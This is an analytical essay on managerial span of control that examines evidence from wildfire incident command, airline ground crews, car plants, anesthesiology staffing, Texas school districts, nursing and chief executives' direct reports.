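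The system has no fixed number of layers. The first qualified officer at the scene becomes the incident commander and is responsible for every job that nobody else has taken on. For decades the guidance was three to seven subordinates per supervisor, preferably five. A commander who has more than seven adds a level of supervisors. When units leave and a supervisor has fewer than three, the commander merges groups or removes the level.

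In the Incident Command System, a "division" on a wildfire is a stretch of the fire's edge and is unrelated to an army division.

| Stage | Engines | Arrangement | Supervisors, including the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 4 | All report to the commander | 1 |
| Second hour | 8 | Five report to the commander, three to a division supervisor | 2 |
| First evening | 20 | Four divisions of five | 5 |
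| Second day | 60 | Twelve teams of five, in three divisions of four teams, under an operations chief | 17 |
| Fourth day | 12 | Three divisions of four | 4 |
| Sixth day | 5 | All report to the commander | 1 |

The commander first has to reorganize when the eighth engine arrives. Two divisions of four would leave the commander with only two subordinates, which is below the range, so in this example the commander keeps five engines and puts the other three under a supervisor. On the second day, an operations chief takes over directing the engines. But a fully staffed incident also has chiefs for planning, logistics and finance, and officers for safety, public information and liaison with other agencies. With the operations chief, the commander has seven subordinates, which is already the top of the range.

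The pentomic division's general also had a spare headquarters, but the Army had designed the division to work without it, and commanders hardly used it. At a fire, everyone expects the organization to change. A captain who ran the whole response at noon may be supervising one division of the response by evening, and no one treats the change as a demotion.

Adding a level still has drawbacks. It requires a trained supervisor, who may have to come from a crew that is fighting the fire, and the commander then hears about the engines secondhand. It also takes the commander's attention when the fire is growing fastest. If the commander starts looking for a supervisor only when the eighth engine arrives, it is probably too late.

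Federal guidance has become looser. The 2008 edition of the *National Incident Management System*, the national framework for emergencies, gave a range of three to seven subordinates per supervisor, with five as the optimum, but said eight to ten might be best in a large police operation. The 2017 edition still calls five optimal but adds that effective management often requires very different ratios. It leaves the number to the judgment of the people at the scene, based on the type of incident, the task, the hazards, the experience of supervisors and subordinates, and how easily they can communicate. Most of these factors resemble the Army Research Institute's.

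### The evidence for five

*The Incident Command System* (2001), by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, is the best-known field study of the system. It uses interviews, observations and documents from a large fire department to explain how an organization with so many rules and ranks could adapt so quickly. Bigley and Roberts found that officers built the structure piece by piece as an incident developed and moved people between roles as needs changed. Authority over a decision could pass to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank. When an approach failed, for example because a roof was about to collapse, the commander could pull everyone back and start again with a new plan. Superiors also let crews improvise within limits.

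This is good evidence that trained firefighters can change their hierarchy during an emergency. It is much weaker evidence about the right number of subordinates, because Bigley and Roberts did not compare supervisors with different spans. They also studied people who shared training, vocabulary and often years of work together. The officers in Ford and colleagues' study had rated the same kind of familiarity highest.

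In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined the work of federal search-and-rescue teams in nine disasters. They concluded that the Incident Command System works best when the responders already form a community and the demands are routine for them. It works less well when much of the response comes from volunteers, improvised groups and agencies with no experience of the system, as happens in most large disasters. A commander can always add a level to the organization chart, but the new level reduces the commander's load only if the people in it know what they are supposed to do. In a 2014 review, Jensen and Waugh found that there was still too little research to say how effective the system is in general.

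None of this work tests the number five. The federal guidance gives the ratio without citing a study, and no published research seems to have compared similar incidents in which supervisors had four, six or nine units. Five is close to traditional military figures and to the consultants' rule that Ford and colleagues criticized, and decades of use have made it familiar. Experienced fire officers may well be right that five works, but they have rarely had a chance to test whether eight would work as well.

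A better argument for a narrow span in this kind of work, whether or not five is the exact limit, is that supervisors need spare capacity for sudden changes. A supervisor at a fire could probably handle more than five crews most of the time. But when the wind changes, all of them may need an answer within the same minute, and one may have to leave its position immediately. A span that suits an average hour is too wide for that minute, so it can be worth paying for supervisors who are not fully busy the rest of the day.

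## Narrower spans at airports and in operating rooms

Airports and hospitals routinely record delays and complications, so researchers there have been able to compare narrow and wide spans, a comparison that is missing for fires. In both places, narrower spans were associated with better results. Airport supervisors with few subordinates had time to coach them. In operating rooms with wide spans, several patients may need the same doctor at the same moment.

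### Flight departures at four airlines

Before a plane can leave, people in about a dozen jobs have to finish their part. They include pilots, gate agents, baggage handlers, cleaners, caterers, fuelers and mechanics, and their work is highly interdependent. If the cleaners start late, passengers have to wait to board, and a late load of freight can hold up everyone else.

Gittell's *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* (2001) tested two opposing predictions about how many supervisors such groups need. Many scholars and managers at the time thought that companies should remove supervisors, because teams would manage themselves better with fewer bosses interfering. An older view held that good supervision takes a lot of time with each person, which requires narrow spans. In *Engaging Co-Workers in Relational Leadership*, Gittell later recalled expecting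 the first view to be right, so that the airlines whose staff worked together best would need the fewest supervisors.

The study covered twelve months at nine airport sites, three run by United and two each by Southwest, American and Continental. Gittell used a survey to measure what she calls relational coordination. According to Brandeis University's *Relational Coordination as a Framework for Performance Improvement and Positive Change*, this covers whether communication between people in different jobs is frequent, timely, accurate and aimed at solving problems, and whether those people share goals, understand one another's work and respect one another.

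American Airlines had an average of 33.8 frontline airport workers per supervisor, and Southwest had 8.7. A supervisor who spent an entire 40-hour week supervising would have 71 minutes for each subordinate at American and more than four and a half hours at Southwest.

Gittell found that subordinates coordinated better when their supervisors had narrower spans, and that this improved performance. The table shows how coordination was related to each measure of performance, after adjusting for the number of flights, their length, passengers and cargo, and how many passengers were making connections. The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much something typically varies. For example, when coordination was one standard deviation higher, complaints were 0.64 standard deviations lower.

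| Performance measure | Change with one standard deviation more coordination |
|---|---|
| Time at the gate per flight | −0.21 |
| Staff time per passenger | −0.42 |
| Customer complaints | −0.64 |
| Lost bags | −0.31 |
| Late arrivals | −0.50 |

Better coordination was therefore associated with faster work and fewer mistakes. Its link with gate time was the weakest, probably because a long flight with many passengers and a lot of cargo takes a long time to prepare however well the staff work together.

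These figures measure the effect of coordination, not of span. If span works entirely through coordination, the effect of span must be smaller. For example, if narrowing spans by one standard deviation raised coordination by half a standard deviation, complaints would fall by half of 0.64, or 0.32.

### What supervisors did with the time

Supervisors at Southwest regularly loaded bags and filled in for people on breaks. This let them see the work firsthand and earned them some respect, so workers were more willing to listen to their advice. After a delay, supervisors asked what had happened and how to avoid it. A station manager told Gittell that if supervisors screamed about a late flight, they would never learn why it was late.

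American's supervisors had little time for any of this. They passed on performance standards, measured results and dealt with the worst offenders, whom one supervisor called "the bad apples". Headquarters wanted to know which group had caused each delay, so supervisors put their effort into assigning blame. Workers complained that their bosses cared only about the weekly report card.

American had replaced direct supervision with standards for results, which is roughly what Mintzberg says allows a wide span. This may work for a bank branch, whose results depend largely on its own staff. But such standards are a poor substitute for supervision when nobody can say which group was responsible for a result. Several groups often contribute to a flight delay, and if each is judged on its own record, it has a reason to blame the others.

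Gittell's explanation also differs from Graicunas's, which held that interlocking work burdened the superior. Gittell cites earlier research in which supervisors of highly interdependent work did not spend significantly more time coordinating it. The workers coordinated more among themselves, as Mintzberg would expect. On her account, a supervisor with a narrow span helps workers coordinate by building shared goals and by explaining how the work turned out, which is hard to see from any one job. Workers should do the coordinating, as advocates of self-managing teams argued, but those advocates wrongly concluded that this required fewer supervisors.

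### How much the airline study can show

Nine sites is a very small sample. Twelve months of data from each site give 108 observations, but a site's span probably changes little from month to month, so these are not 108 separate tests of span. With only nine independent observations, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

Southwest and American also differed in much besides their spans. Brandeis University lists other ways to improve coordination, such as hiring and training people for teamwork and making groups jointly accountable, and a company that pays for many supervisors may well do these things too. American had been cutting supervisors for a decade to become leaner. Its workers may have resented the cuts, or the use of performance figures against them, however many supervisors remained. Good performance can improve relationships as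 well as result from them, since people have less to quarrel about when flights leave on time.

American's span of 33.8 can be disputed in the same way as the figure for the Sears buyers. The airline appointed some frontline staff as lead agents to help supervisors direct operations. Lockheed would have counted such help as a reason for a wider span. But the lead agents were not managers and had no responsibility for coaching, feedback or discipline, so they didn't do the part of supervision Gittell considered most important.

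Narrow spans add less to an airline's costs than the number of extra supervisors might suggest. For every 100 frontline workers, a span of 33.8 requires about three supervisors and a span of 8.7 requires between eleven and twelve, so each frontline worker has to get about 8% more done to keep the total number of employees per flight the same. The gain needed to cover the added cost is larger because supervisors earn more than baggage handlers, but Southwest's supervisors also handled baggage, which reduces it. An 8% gain seems achievable if coordination is otherwise bad, but it would be harder to achieve at a station that already runs well.

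### Car plants

Car plants are a harder test of the case for narrow spans, because they do the kind of routine work for which Woodward found an average first-line span of 48. *Managing span of control efficiency and effectiveness* (El-Khalil and El-Kassar, 2016) examined the chassis, trim and assembly departments of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors plants. As spans widened, the quality of cars before rework fell, and lost output and injuries rose, except that the span in the chassis department had no significant effect on injuries.

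This does not contradict Woodward, who described the spans that mass producers had but did not test whether somewhat narrower ones would have worked better. A span of 48 may be possible when work is routine and still have drawbacks.

El-Khalil and El-Kassar concluded that the lower the span, the better the results. Research on Texas school districts does not support this pattern, and it must have a limit even in car plants, since otherwise the best span would be one worker per supervisor. They also compared spans before and after 2009, when General Motors and Chrysler went through bankruptcy. Plants that widened their spans then were probably also losing experienced workers and changing what they built, and either could have affected quality and injuries.

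### One anesthesiologist, several operations

In American hospitals, one anesthesiologist often directs the anesthesia for several operations at once. A nurse anesthetist or another trained clinician stays with each patient throughout. The anesthesiologist comes in for the most demanding parts, such as putting the patient under and waking them up, and when something goes wrong. The number of operations the anesthesiologist directs at once is in effect their span.

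Anesthesiologists rarely direct more than four operations at once, although most of the usual determinants favor a wide span. Their subordinates are highly trained, the procedures are standardized, and what happens in one operating room seldom affects the work in the next, so Urwick's limit of five or six would not apply. The best evidence available suggests that even four operations may be too many for some patients.

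Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, used the records of adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery and stayed in hospital, at 23 American hospitals from 2010 to 2017. For each patient, they used the times at which anesthesiologists signed in and out to calculate the average number of operations the anesthesiologist was covering during the surgery. If an anesthesiologist covered two rooms for two hours of a three-hour operation and four rooms for the other hour, the average would be 2.67.

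Patients with busy anesthesiologists may differ from the rest, so the team used propensity-score matching. They estimated from the records how likely each patient was to end up in a particular group, given the patient's health, operation and hospital, and then compared patients with similar likelihoods. Matching left 578,815 of the 866,453 patients. For 48,555 of them, the anesthesiologist was covering no other operation. The main comparison was among the other three groups.

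| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Died or had a major complication | Extra cases per 1,000 patients | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | – | 1 (baseline) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% | 1.9 | 1.04 (1.01–1.08) |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% | 6.9 | 1.15 (1.09–1.21) |

The outcome combines death within 30 days with six kinds of major complication: heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding and infection. The 14% increase between the top and bottom rows means that about one more patient in 145 died or had a major complication. The increase from the middle group to the busiest was also statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.10, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*.

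The people involved would hardly notice a difference of this size. An anesthesiologist whose team treats 1,000 such patients a year would see about 58 bad outcomes instead of 51, and chance alone moves the figure up or down by about seven in a typical year. Experience is therefore a poor guide to whether a span is slightly too wide, including for fire officers, who see far fewer serious accidents. But if the wide span caused the difference, about 460 more patients had bad outcomes among the 67,010 in the busiest group.

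### Did the wide span cause the complications?

Hospitals did not assign patients to anesthesiologists at random, and matching can correct only for differences that the records contain. A hospital that is short of anesthesiologists one day may also be short of nurses, recovery beds and senior surgeons. In that case, patients would do worse on days with wide spans even if the span itself had no effect.

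Bias could also make the measured effect of a wide span smaller than the true one. Sachin Kheterpal, an anesthesiologist at the University of Michigan, said that his profession considers it possible to cover four rooms but would do so only in situations that seem safe. If schedulers do this well, the busiest anesthesiologists get easier patients, including some whose records don't show that they are healthier.

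A hidden factor could explain away the odds ratio of 1.15 only if, by a standard calculation, it were at least about 1.6 times as common among patients of the busiest anesthesiologists and also multiplied the risk by about 1.6. Something like a badly understaffed day could meet both conditions, though the matching has probably removed some of its effect. For the odds ratio of 1.04, both figures fall to about 1.2, which many factors could reach. The result for three to four operations is therefore much more convincing than the one for two to three.

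Another weakness is that the combined outcome includes complications, such as urinary problems, that may have little to do with whether the anesthesiologist was in the room. The team also took all the complications from hospital discharge diagnosis codes. The averages do not show when the anesthesiologist was busiest. A patient whose anesthesiologist covered an average of 2.67 rooms may have had a complication while the anesthesiologist was covering two rooms or four, so the data cannot show whether it happened when help came late.

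In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, Kheterpal said other researchers still needed to replicate the result. The university's hospitals rarely let an anesthesiologist cover four rooms. The study included few operations in which residents (doctors still in training) were heavily involved, so its figures may not hold where residents do most of the work.

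### When two patients need the same doctor

The extra harm most likely occurs because critical moments in different operations coincide. Suppose each operation needs the anesthesiologist 10% of the time, independently of the others. With two operations, both need the anesthesiologist at once 1% of the time. With three, at least two need the anesthesiologist at once 2.8% of the time, and with four, 5.2%. Doubling the span from two to four doubles the average supervisory load but makes overlaps about five times as common.

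The reason is that any two operations can need the anesthesiologist at the same time, and two operations make one pair, three make three and four make six. These pairs are the cross relationships in Graicunas's minimum count. They matter here even though the patients have nothing to do with one another, because the nurse anesthetists all rely on the same person, and a patient who cannot breathe can't wait for the anesthesiologist to finish next door. In an accounting firm, a partner who gets two questions at once can usually answer one of them later.

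Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, measured how often this would happen at a Philadelphia hospital, using a year of records covering 15,656 cases in 24 operating rooms. For each minute, they worked out how many patients needed an anesthesiologist present, either for tasks such as putting patients under, turning them over and removing breathing tubes, or for prolonged alarms such as two minutes of low blood oxygen. They counted a lapse in supervision whenever too few anesthesiologists were available for at least five minutes.

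There would have been at least one lapse on 35% of days with two rooms per anesthesiologist and on 99% of days with three, even assuming that any free anesthesiologist could step in for a colleague. In one example, two anesthesiologists cover six rooms. At 8:35 one is treating a patient whose airways have tightened and the other is supervising the removal of a breathing tube in a colleague's room, so a third patient has to wait to be anesthetized.

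Most of the clashes were not simultaneous emergencies. The prolonged alarms made up less than 15% of the critical minutes, although Epstein and Dexter deliberately left out many lesser ones. Demand for anesthesiologists peaked by 8 a.m. nearly every day, because the hospital started most rooms at about the same time and each first patient needed an anesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes. A lapse at that hour would often mean only a late start. Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought an experienced nurse anesthetist could handle a simple case without the anesthesiologist in the room, as long as help was close by.

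The schedule of operations therefore limits the span as much as the medical work does, and a hospital can change the schedule. When Epstein and Dexter left out the early-morning peak, three rooms per anesthesiologist led to a lapse on only 14% of days. Hospitals could get this benefit by staggering the first operations or bringing in extra anesthesiologists for the first hour. But when Epstein and Dexter also counted the staff needed for lunch and other breaks, the figure rose again to 62%. With two rooms, it was only 2%. A hospital that widened the span to three rooms would have to hire more staff to cover breaks, which would use up some of the savings.

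Sharing anesthesiologists across many rooms also helps. Paoletti and Marty's earlier French simulation, which Epstein and Dexter set out to check, found fewer lapses in larger groups of operating rooms, where someone is more likely to be free. At two rooms per anesthesiologist, the risk of a lapse ranged from 14% to 87%, depending on the number of rooms and the length of the operations. Shorter operations raised the risk because they involve more starts and finishes. Adding one anesthesiologist with no assigned rooms greatly reduced it, much as a fire commander benefits from supervisors with time to spare.

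Later work has mostly strengthened the case for more staff. Dexter, Epstein and Titler reviewed 22 studies from 17 hospitals in *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed* (2024). A suite of 24 rooms needed at least 14 anesthesiologists, a span of about 1.7 rooms each, to attend every critical event on more than 90% of days. Hospitals needed still more people to avoid wasting time between operations, because examining the next patients, giving breaks and deciding which case goes where came up much more often than urgent problems. Dexter and his colleagues therefore expected AI that makes operations safer to do little for productivity, and saw more promise in software that helps anesthesiologists decide what to do next.

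## Wider spans in Texas school districts

In the 1990s, Texas school districts with more teachers per administrator had slightly higher test scores. At Gittell's airports and in Burns's operating rooms, by contrast, narrower spans went with better results. Meier and Bohte found the Texas pattern when they tested Gulick's three determinants of span and Woodward's finding that successful firms had spans typical of their kind of production.

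The researchers wanted to study many organizations that all did the same work, so they used 678 Texas school districts with more than 500 students. Records for 1994 to 1997 gave them about 2,700 district-years. They left out more than 300 smaller districts because the superintendent there is often also the principal, which leaves little hierarchy to study.

### How they measured spans and determinants

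The first-line span in the study is the number of teachers per school administrator, such as a principal or assistant principal. It averaged 13.8, with a standard deviation of 3.3, and ranged from 3.0 to 30.5. The middle-management span is the number of school administrators per administrator in the district's central office, and it averaged 2.4.

These are staffing ratios, which may differ from the number of people who report to each administrator. A school with 42 teachers, a principal and two assistant principals has 14 teachers per administrator. But if the assistants handle discipline and timetables while everyone reports to the principal, the principal's span is 44. So the study is better evidence about how many administrators a district needs than about how many teachers one principal can supervise.

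Meier and Bohte measured diversity with an index borrowed from economists, who use it to measure market concentration. They squared each group's percentage share, added the squares and subtracted the total from 10,000. A district whose students all belong to one ethnic group scores 0, and one that is half Anglo (non-Hispanic white) and half Latino scores 5,000. They calculated the index for students' ethnicity, as a rough guide to how much students' educational needs vary. They also calculated it for the distribution of teachers across six programs, such as regular, special and bilingual education, and of all staff across six occupations.

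The researchers measured stability by the change in enrollment, the share of teachers who left each year and the teachers' average experience. They measured dispersion by the number of campuses, and they added total staff as a measure of size. The table shows how the first-line span differed with each measure when the others stayed the same.

| Measure | Difference between districts | Teachers per administrator |
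|---|---|---|
| Variety of students | 1,000 index points more | −0.11 |
| Variety of teaching programs | 1,000 index points more | +0.12 |
| Variety of staff roles | 1,000 index points more | −2.07 |
| Total staff | Twice as many | +1.15 |
| Campuses | Ten more | −0.39 (not significant) |
| Teachers leaving each year | 10 percentage points more | −0.27 |
| Growth in enrollment | 10 percentage points more | +0.06 (not significant) |
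| Teachers' average experience | Five years more | +0.36 |

(The figure for total staff assumes that Meier and Bohte used natural logarithms.)

Most of these results are in the direction Gulick would have expected. Spans were narrower where students and staff roles were more varied and where more teachers left, and wider where teachers had more experience. But several of the differences are tiny. The largest possible difference in student variety, between a district with one ethnic group and a district with three of equal size, is associated with a difference in span of less than one teacher per administrator.

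The result for staff roles looks much stronger, partly because of how Meier and Bohte measured variety. School administrators are one of the six occupations in their index, so hiring more of them usually increases a district's measured variety and narrows its first-line span, whether or not varied roles make supervision harder.

The effect of size may also arise because every school needs a principal, however few teachers it has. A district with small schools will therefore have narrow spans even if its teachers need little supervision. Meier and Bohte instead suggest that large organizations can employ specialists, who need less oversight.

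Meier and Bohte used the same idea to explain why varied teaching programs went with wider spans, the exception in the table. A special education or bilingual teacher knows the program better than the principal does and tends to work independently. If each teacher handles one kind of student, the school can offer many programs without giving the principal more problems to solve. Gulick expected varied work to narrow the span, but he was thinking of a superior who has to understand all of it. Meier and Bohte's closing guidelines nevertheless recommend narrow first-line spans where "production technologies" are diverse, which is the opposite of what they found.

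Teacher turnover had no detectable effect on middle-management spans, presumably because principals deal with new teachers and central offices don't. Districts with more experienced teachers had narrower spans at that level, which Meier and Bohte had not predicted. They conclude that Gulick was right about all three determinants but that each takes a different form at different levels. This overstates the evidence for dispersion, since the number of campuses had no statistically significant effect at either level.

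### Test scores and the typical span

To test Woodward's finding, Meier and Bohte treated the span that their equations predicted from a district's size, diversity and stability as typical for that district. They combined the gaps between actual and predicted spans at both levels into a single distance. If typical spans are best, districts with larger distances should have lower scores on the state's tests of basic skills.

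Districts whose spans were further from the average had higher scores, by 0.42 points for each unit of distance, after adjustment for teachers' pay and experience, class size, spending on instruction, and the proportions of black, Latino and poor students. This is evidence against the idea that the average span is best, at least for schools.

This doesn't show that unusually narrow spans were good too, because the distance measure doesn't distinguish them from unusually wide ones. The widest middle-management span was nearly seven standard deviations above the mean and the narrowest was less than two below, so the districts with the largest distances must mostly have had wide spans.

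Meier and Bohte's next analysis used the spans themselves, and its results fit this reading. Each additional teacher per administrator was associated with 0.11 more points on the tests, and each additional school administrator per central administrator with 0.31 more.

A district with a first-line span one standard deviation above the mean, or about 17 teachers per administrator, would score only 0.36 points higher than the average district. Moving from the narrowest span in the data to the widest would add three points. One fewer student per class was associated with a score 0.93 points higher, the same difference as eight or nine more teachers per administrator. The model's predictions typically missed a district's actual score by about seven points, so a parent or superintendent could not have noticed the effect of span.

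It is also uncertain whether span had any effect. The result is statistically significant by the usual test, but the 2,700 district-years are not independent observations because the same districts appear four times, a problem the monthly airline data shared. If nothing had changed from year to year, the true margin of error would be about twice as large, and none of the results for span would be significant. Meier and Bohte adjusted for differences between years, but that doesn't correct for counting the same districts repeatedly.

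The analysis also did not adjust for district size, even though size was the strongest predictor of first-line spans. If large districts got better results for some other reason, such as a wider choice of courses or better recruitment, those results would appear to come from wide spans.

However, the 0.11 points may leave out part of the benefit of wide spans. A district with fewer administrators has more money for teachers and so can have smaller classes, but the comparison holds class size constant, which excludes any gain from that. If a district with 138 teachers, ten administrators and classes of 20 raised its span from 13.8 to 14.8, it would free about 0.7 of an administrator's post. Using the money for teachers would cut the average class by 0.1 students, which by Meier and Bohte's figures is worth another 0.09 points. The combined benefit, about 0.2 points, would still be very small.

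### Do good schools get wider spans?

A district whose scores fall may appoint an assistant principal to deal with truancy and a coordinator for a new tutoring program. Its span then narrows because its results are poor, so anyone who compares districts in a single year will find narrow spans and low scores together, even if the new administrators are helping.

Education researchers have argued for decades about whether administrators cause poor results or poor results lead schools to hire administrators. *Hønen eller ægget?* ("The chicken or the egg?") (Thorgaard and Andersen, 2014) describes both sides. John Chubb and Terry Moe held that administrators cause poor results. They argued that politicians load schools with initiatives and need administrators to enforce them, and that teachers then lose the freedom to use their own judgment. Kevin Smith and Kenneth Meier, who also studied spans,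 held that schools with struggling students hire administrators to run programs for those students and to relieve teachers of paperwork.

Meier and two other colleagues had already tested this in a study of Texas schools published in 2000, and found that poor results led to more administrators. This weakens the case for using the span study to justify cutting administrators, since the districts with few of them may have had fewer problems.

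Thorgaard and Andersen found the same in Denmark. They compared each municipality's administrative staff per 100 pupils with its pupils' grades in written Danish and mathematics from 2002 to 2006. They used a Granger test, which checks whether past values of one variable improve predictions of another beyond what its own past values can predict. Low grades predicted more administrators later, but having more administrators did not predict lower grades.

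A Granger test cannot prove causation, because a municipality that expects a difficult group of pupils may hire administrators before the grades fall. Thorgaard and Andersen also counted office staff and school psychologists, who may supervise nobody. Still, the order of events in both countries suggests that at least part of the Texas correlation exists because results affect spans.

Differences in managers' ability can also make wide spans look more effective than they are. A good decision by a manager with forty subordinates affects more people than the same decision by one with four, so a company has reason to give its most able managers the largest groups. Smeets, Waldman and Warzynski (2019), in *Performance, Career Dynamics, and Span of Control*, tested a version of this idea in which a company gradually learns how good each manager is, and found support for it in the records of a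 single firm. If a company assigns managers this way, wide spans will go with good results even if every manager would do better with fewer people.

Few researchers have studied what happens when spans change. A doctoral dissertation, *Measuring the Impact of Reducing Principal Supervisors’ Leadership Portfolios*, examined large school districts that assigned fewer schools to each principal supervisor. Overall, the reduction had minimal impact on academic outcomes, though it seemed to matter more in elementary than in secondary schools. Blazar and Schueler (2022), in *Why Do School Districts Matter?*, reviewed research on how districts affect students and called for much more causal evidence.

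### Other results from the same districts

Meier and Bohte had used the same 678 districts and the same four years in two earlier papers. The first, *Ode to Luther Gulick* (2000), proposed that the best span lies somewhere in the middle. *Not too narrow, not too broad* (Jacobsen, Hansen and Pedersen, 2023) explains that, in this theory, narrowing a span replaces people who do the work with people who manage it, while widening it weakens supervision and coordination. Meier and Bohte tested the theory in the 2000 paper and found that spans significantly affected student performance.

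The 2003 result that wider is better is compatible with a best span in the middle if most Texas districts were below that best span. If the best ratio were 20 teachers per administrator, for example, nearly all the districts could have gained from a wider span, and a straight line fitted to their data would slope upward. But a straight line cannot show where the gains stop, just as it could not show the peak in Woodward's first-line spans, so the 2003 figures do not support a span of 40.

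In the second paper, *Structure and the Performance of Public Organizations* (2001), Bohte and Meier argued that span matters most when a task is moderately difficult, because easy tasks go well and very hard ones go badly however many supervisors there are. The Texas data fitted this pattern, so the 0.11 points may be an average of larger effects in some districts and almost none in others. But the tests could also have produced the pattern, because scores have little room to rise where nearly every student has already mastered the basic skills, even if a change in span improves teaching.

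Nick Theobald and Sean Nicholson-Crotty objected in 2005 that public organizations have several goals. In *The Many Faces of Span of Control*, a study of nearly 600 public bureaucracies, they found some evidence that changing a structure to improve one result can make another worse. For example, a principal with few teachers might have time to follow up on students about to drop out, but this would barely affect average scores in basic skills. They also found that the relationship between span and performance had a very different shape from the one recent theory had proposed.

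The studies disagree partly because they addressed different questions. One tested for a best span between the extremes, another fitted a straight line, a third separated easy tasks from hard ones, and Theobald and Nicholson-Crotty compared several goals. The three papers by Meier and Bohte also do not independently confirm one another, because any peculiarity of Texas schools in those years would affect them all.

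Meier and Bohte expected their results to hold mainly for organizations like schools, where highly trained people use their own judgment. Teachers spend most of the day alone with a class, and one teacher's bad lesson rarely keeps a colleague from teaching well. Airport crews have to finish their work together, which may explain why they gain more from additional supervisors.

### Nurse managers

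Nurses are also trained professionals, but nurse managers have much wider spans than school administrators. A study by the American Organization for Nursing Leadership and the company Laudio found a median of 46 employees per manager (Hatfield, 2024, *What Are the Benefits of Lowering Span of Control?*). In Spanish public hospitals, a nurse manager supervises an average of 27 registered nurses, and including assistants and technicians can double or triple that number.

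A hospital ward never closes, so most of these people are not at work at the same time. If all 46 worked 40 hours a week, about eleven would be on duty at any moment. A manager who also works 40 hours is there for less than a quarter of the week and has to rely on others to supervise the remaining shifts.

*Nurse Manager Span of Control in Hospital Settings* (2023), a review of 21 articles, found that wide spans were associated with more medication errors, more infections caught in hospital and less satisfied patients. One study also linked wide spans to more staff accidents. The results for nurses' job satisfaction and turnover were mixed, and some nurses with a distant manager had more flexibility and opportunity to develop professionally.

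Only three of the 21 articles dealt mainly with patients. A ward with a wide span may also have sicker patients or too few nurses, either of which could lead to errors and infections. None of the studies assigned spans at random, and only three were quasi-experiments, which compare groups or periods without random assignment. In one study, the staff's commitment to their organization improved after it appointed more nurse managers. This is more convincing than a comparison between wards that always had different spans, although the staff may have responded to the attention as much as to the narrower span.

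Jacobsen and his colleagues surveyed 393 nursing managers and 1,699 nurses in Danish hospitals and found some support for the theory that medium spans are best. Nurses whose managers had medium spans reported more active leadership and higher job satisfaction than those whose managers had narrow or wide ones. The survey did not measure how patients fared, and hospitals may have given medium spans to the wards that were easiest to run. Bro, Langagergaard and Jacobsen noted a lack of studies that follow the same people as spans change in *Span of control and leadership satisfaction in public and private organizations*.

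Some hospitals in the United States and Canada use a tool from the Ottawa Hospital that scores eight indicators of a manager's unit, staff and programs, much as Lockheed scored its managers' jobs. But nobody has established the right number of subordinates per manager. AONL's *Span of Accountability* (2025) describes the guidance in the literature as varied and an evidence-based framework for the role as hard to find.

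### A review across industries

In 2021 the Center for Evidence-Based Management, which reviews research for managers, assessed studies of span of control in many kinds of organization. *CEBMa Guideline for Rapid Evidence Assessments in Management and Organizations*, by Barends, Rousseau and Briner, requires such a review to state its question and to be transparent enough for others to check and repeat.

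The review found no single best number, according to the Zimbabwe Independent's *What is the optimum number of subordinates for a manager*. Average spans in the studies ranged from nine to 77. One study found an average of 30 in human services and 16 in technical services. Larger spans generally went with worse performance, contrary to the Texas result. But the review also concluded that organizations can have wider spans where employees are expert and can make their own decisions, which describes teachers well.

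The correlation of −0.75 between span and group performance in the newspaper's summary comes from Gittell's airline study. If it was calculated from her nine airport sites, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to −0.94, so the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the wide span or the poor result came first. For example, the review links wide spans to higher turnover among managers. Overwork is a plausible reason, but resignations can also widen spans, because when a manager resigns, a colleague often takes over the team until the company finds a replacement.

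## Chief executives' spans and the cost of referred problems

Chief executives of large American companies had about five direct subordinates in the late 1980s and almost ten in the mid-2000s. In the years between, databases and email made it much easier to look things up and to ask a superior for help. In an economic model published in 2000, such changes can affect spans because subordinates use up a superior's time when they meet problems they cannot solve. Economists have since tested the model on factories and extended it to companies that use AI.

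### Who reports to the chief executive

Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, examined job descriptions, reporting relationships and pay at more than 300 large US firms. They found that significantly more positions reported to the chief executive than before, and that there were fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads. Neilson and Wulf (2012), in *How Many Direct Reports?*, combined these data with later research on Fortune 500 companies.

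| Period | Average number of positions reporting to the chief executive |
|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 4.7 |
| 1991–1995 | 5.3 |
| 1996–1999 | 6.5 |
| 2004–2008 | 9.8 |

Many companies abolished the post of chief operating officer, a deputy who runs several parts of the business for the chief executive. About 55% of Fortune 500 companies had one in 1986 and 45% in 1999. When a company drops the post, the deputy's subordinates usually report to the chief executive instead. Sara Mathew, who took over Dun & Bradstreet in 2010, kept the six people who had reported to her predecessor, added the ten she had supervised as chief operating officer, and did not fill her old job.

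Few companies can have changed as much as hers. Even if every deputy whose post disappeared had left ten subordinates to the chief executive, a drop of ten percentage points in the share of companies with a deputy would have added only about one position to the average span, which rose by almost two before 2000. Functional specialists, such as the heads of marketing and information technology, account for 80% of the rise up to 2004–2008, or about four of the five extra positions.

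This is hard to reconcile with Urwick's rule, because the work of such specialists touches every division and therefore interlocks heavily. Neilson and Wulf think that chief executives wanted a direct view of matters their predecessors had been content to delegate, and that new technology let them reach more people. If so, the wider span meant that chief executives were more involved. Mathew found that she was "often in the middle unnecessarily", because two subordinates who had to work together would come to her when they could have talked to each other. She withdrew from some of these matters and later cut her span to seven.

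According to Neilson and Wulf, a chief executive's span is commonly widest in the first year, while they are still learning the business and judging its managers, and shrinks to about six direct reports as they prepare to leave. The average span in any one year therefore depends partly on how many chief executives are new.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. The grouped results of the 1951 survey of company presidents imply that the 100 heads of large companies averaged at least about seven subordinates each. The two sources may have counted positions differently, but 4.7 looks unusually low, and part of the later doubling may have been a return to earlier levels.

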